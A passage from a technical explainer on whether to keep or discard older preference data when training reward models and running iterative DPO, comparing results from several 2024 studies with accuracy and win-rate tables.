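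A large pool of older labels can outweigh such a correction. Suppose a developer has 40,000 old pairs of responses that differ in emoji use, and annotators chose the response with more emojis in 60% of them. Under new guidelines, annotators choose it in only 30% of 10,000 new pairs. In the combined data, the response with more emojis is still the chosen one in 54% of pairs. A reward model trained on everything could therefore keep rewarding emojis, while one trained only on the new pairs would penalize them. To keep the rest of the old data, the developer could relabel the affected pairs or leave out only those.

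Nie and colleagues otherwise changed their guidelines as little as possible. They credit this consistency for the lack of conflict between old and new batches of their reward model data.

### What new batches add to a reward model

The *CharacterFlywheel* reward models show most clearly what happens as preference data accumulates. Each started from Llama 3.1 70B and trained on all batches up to a certain date in 2024. The table shows their accuracy on pairs of possible replies that annotators compared after reading a finished conversation.

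| Newest batch in training | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Adding a batch raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points. After later batches were added, the December model's accuracy on each of the three earlier batches was only 1.4 to 2.9 points higher than when that batch first entered training. On pairs from live chats between annotators and the model, adding a batch raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points, while accuracy on older batches later changed by −1.3 to +3.6 points.

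Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contains fairly distinct preferences and that the reward model can learn new preferences without forgetting old ones. Label noise may also hide some improvement on older batches. In a separate experiment with three annotators per pair, training raised the accuracy of one type of reward model by about four points on pairs where all three agreed. The same models improved by about one point at most when the test used one randomly chosen label per pair.

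The table doesn't show whether keeping the old batches was worthwhile, because Nie and colleagues did not train a reward model on the latest batch alone. The September model was right on only 57.5% of the December pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, so the September data seems to contain little information about preferences in December. A model trained only on the December data might therefore have judged the December pairs nearly as well. It might also have done poorly on the September pairs, but this would matter only if the policy still wrote similar responses or returned to them later.

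Old data seems to lose value faster for the policy. Nie and colleagues ran reinforcement learning twice from the same checkpoint, once with prompts from conversations with the latest model and once with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement among people who used it at all, and a broader measure of how regularly people used it was 1.6% higher.

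Each prompt here contains the conversation so far, including the earlier model's replies, so training on old prompts teaches the policy to continue conversations it would no longer have. However, the test didn't involve old preference labels, and higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

The team still kept some old pairs for DPO, which it used only for small fixes to safety and style. It included Llama 3.1's preference data, along with that model's SFT data, to preserve general skills. This only partly worked. The seventh version came close to Meta's own 70-billion-parameter chat model on IFEval (84.8% against 87.5%) but scored much lower on a mathematics test (50.5% against 68.0%). The mathematics score reflects the whole training process, so it doesn't show how much the old data helped.

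### New pairs against more pairs

Researchers who use iterative DPO usually discard the preference pairs from earlier rounds. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B Chat on about 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to each problem. They paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, and trained with the DPO loss plus an SFT loss on the correct solutions. The next round started from the new model, also used it as the reference model, and trained only on new pairs.

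Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% in the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% in the next three. To check whether the second round helped only by adding data, Pang and colleagues also ran a single round with twice as many pairs. That run reached 74.8%. Two rounds reached 78.0% with about the same total number of pairs, so pairs from the updated model were more useful than additional pairs from the original one. The second round also used a new reference model, which may account for part of the difference.

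They mention that adding first-round pairs to the second round could help further, but leave testing this to future work.

Pang and colleagues discarded pairs from earlier rounds, but their training still repeated some data. They used the same problems in every round and always included the human-written solution among the correct ones, so a model could train on the same solution in all four rounds. They suggest that the gains shrank because the set of problems was fixed.

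The supply of new pairs can also shrink. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the first round produced about 20,000 pairs, the second 11,000 and the third only 5,000, because the improved model answered many questions correctly every time. Pang and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 updates per round. With batches of 16, as in the GSM8K experiment, that would allow about three passes over the first round's pairs and almost 13 over the third's. They chose the training length on a development set, so the actual number of passes may be lower. But a developer who discards old pairs and keeps the same limit on updates can end up repeating the new pairs more often.

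### More rounds with less data in each

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) split a fixed number of preference pairs into different numbers of rounds and trained Mistral 7B Instruct for one epoch per round. Using more, smaller rounds gave higher peak scores and more stable training, but shrinking the rounds further eventually brought little benefit. They settled on 20,000 pairs per round, or about 78 updates at their batch size of 256.

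This result supports collecting fresh data often but doesn't show whether to keep the old data. With more rounds, the model also wrote new prompts more often, and the reference model changed more often. Shen and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the more recent feedback and the updated reference model.

Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of the responses' source. They trained the same model on UltraFeedback prompts, first with responses from other language models and then with its own. The same reward model ranked the responses in both cases.

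| Responses in the pairs | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From other models | 16.4% | 20.8% | 1,623 |
| From the model itself | 25.2% | 23.7% | 2,198 |

The model's own responses worked better than those from an unrelated model, but much of the apparent gain came from longer answers. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 8.8 points, but by only 2.9 after adjusting for length. A preference pair from the previous round should be closer to the current policy than a pair from an unrelated model, so reusing it probably does less harm than this comparison suggests.

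Repeated rounds made the length problem worse. Shen and colleagues warn that it can eventually lower performance and prevent further rounds from helping. Mixing in old pairs with shorter responses might counteract this, but Shen and colleagues did not test that and changed the training loss instead.

### Rounds that lowered scores

*TIMO* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to reason about time, such as the order and duration of events. It first fine-tuned the model on mathematics, then applied DPO to pairs of the model's own correct and incorrect answers, drawn only from tasks that need no calculation. The table shows accuracy on these tasks and on tasks that need calculation, such as converting between time formats.

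| Rounds of DPO | Tasks without calculation | Tasks with calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5% | 63.9% |
| 2 | 80.9% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 80.1% | 57.8% |

The 1.4-point drop on the first group could be chance on a test of 1,900 questions. The 6.1-point drop on the second group is too large to be chance, and it affected the tasks that the DPO data left out. This looks like forgetting, and including preference pairs from those tasks or some of the earlier mathematics data might have prevented it.

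The number of epochs may matter more than the number of rounds here. The main recipe used nine epochs of DPO, three times as many as Zephyr. If each round also used nine, three rounds would total 27 epochs. Su and colleagues suggest that one round was enough and that further training did harm. They don't say whether later rounds kept the earlier pairs, so the result is not evidence for or against discarding them.

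New prompts may help a model benefit from more rounds. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model different mathematics problems in each round and treated the model's most common answer to each problem as correct. Its score on the MATH benchmark rose in all five rounds, from 55.0% to 57.8%. Mathstral 7B got the same problems in every round, and its score rose from 66.7% to 68.6% in two rounds, then fell to 68.2%.

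Jiao and colleagues argue that a fixed set of prompts leads to overfitting, because the model stops finding new correct solutions to learn from. But the two models also differed in their starting scores and the source of their problems, and a fall of 0.4 points is small. Mathstral may instead have had less room to improve.

### Choosing which pairs to keep

A developer can keep some preference pairs from a round and discard others. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied which new pairs are worth labeling in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, and their results also suggest which old ones might be worth keeping. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO over several rounds, starting each round from the previous round's checkpoint and using the SFT model as a fixed reference. A reward model, rather than human annotators, labeled the pairs.

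Before labeling, they ranked possible pairs by the implicit reward margin, which is small when the model assigns the two responses similar implicit rewards. Training on pairs with small margins improved the model round after round, while random pairs brought little or no improvement after the first round. In one single-round experiment, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to 15,000 others lowered the win rate.

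With a fixed reference model, pairs that the policy has already learned also have large margins, but repeating them would mostly waste compute rather than do similar harm, because the model's ranking already agrees with their labels. The new labels, by contrast, disagreed with the model's ranking in almost 40% of the large-margin pairs, and DPO pushes hardest on those.

The more useful old pairs are probably those that the current policy still ranks wrongly, or correctly but by a small margin. Some of these will have wrong or outdated labels, so a developer would need to check them before reusing them. Yang and colleagues did not test such a filter on old data. They found that a fixed labeling budget is more effective when developers spend more of it in the early rounds, which would leave a larger share of the labels in the older data.
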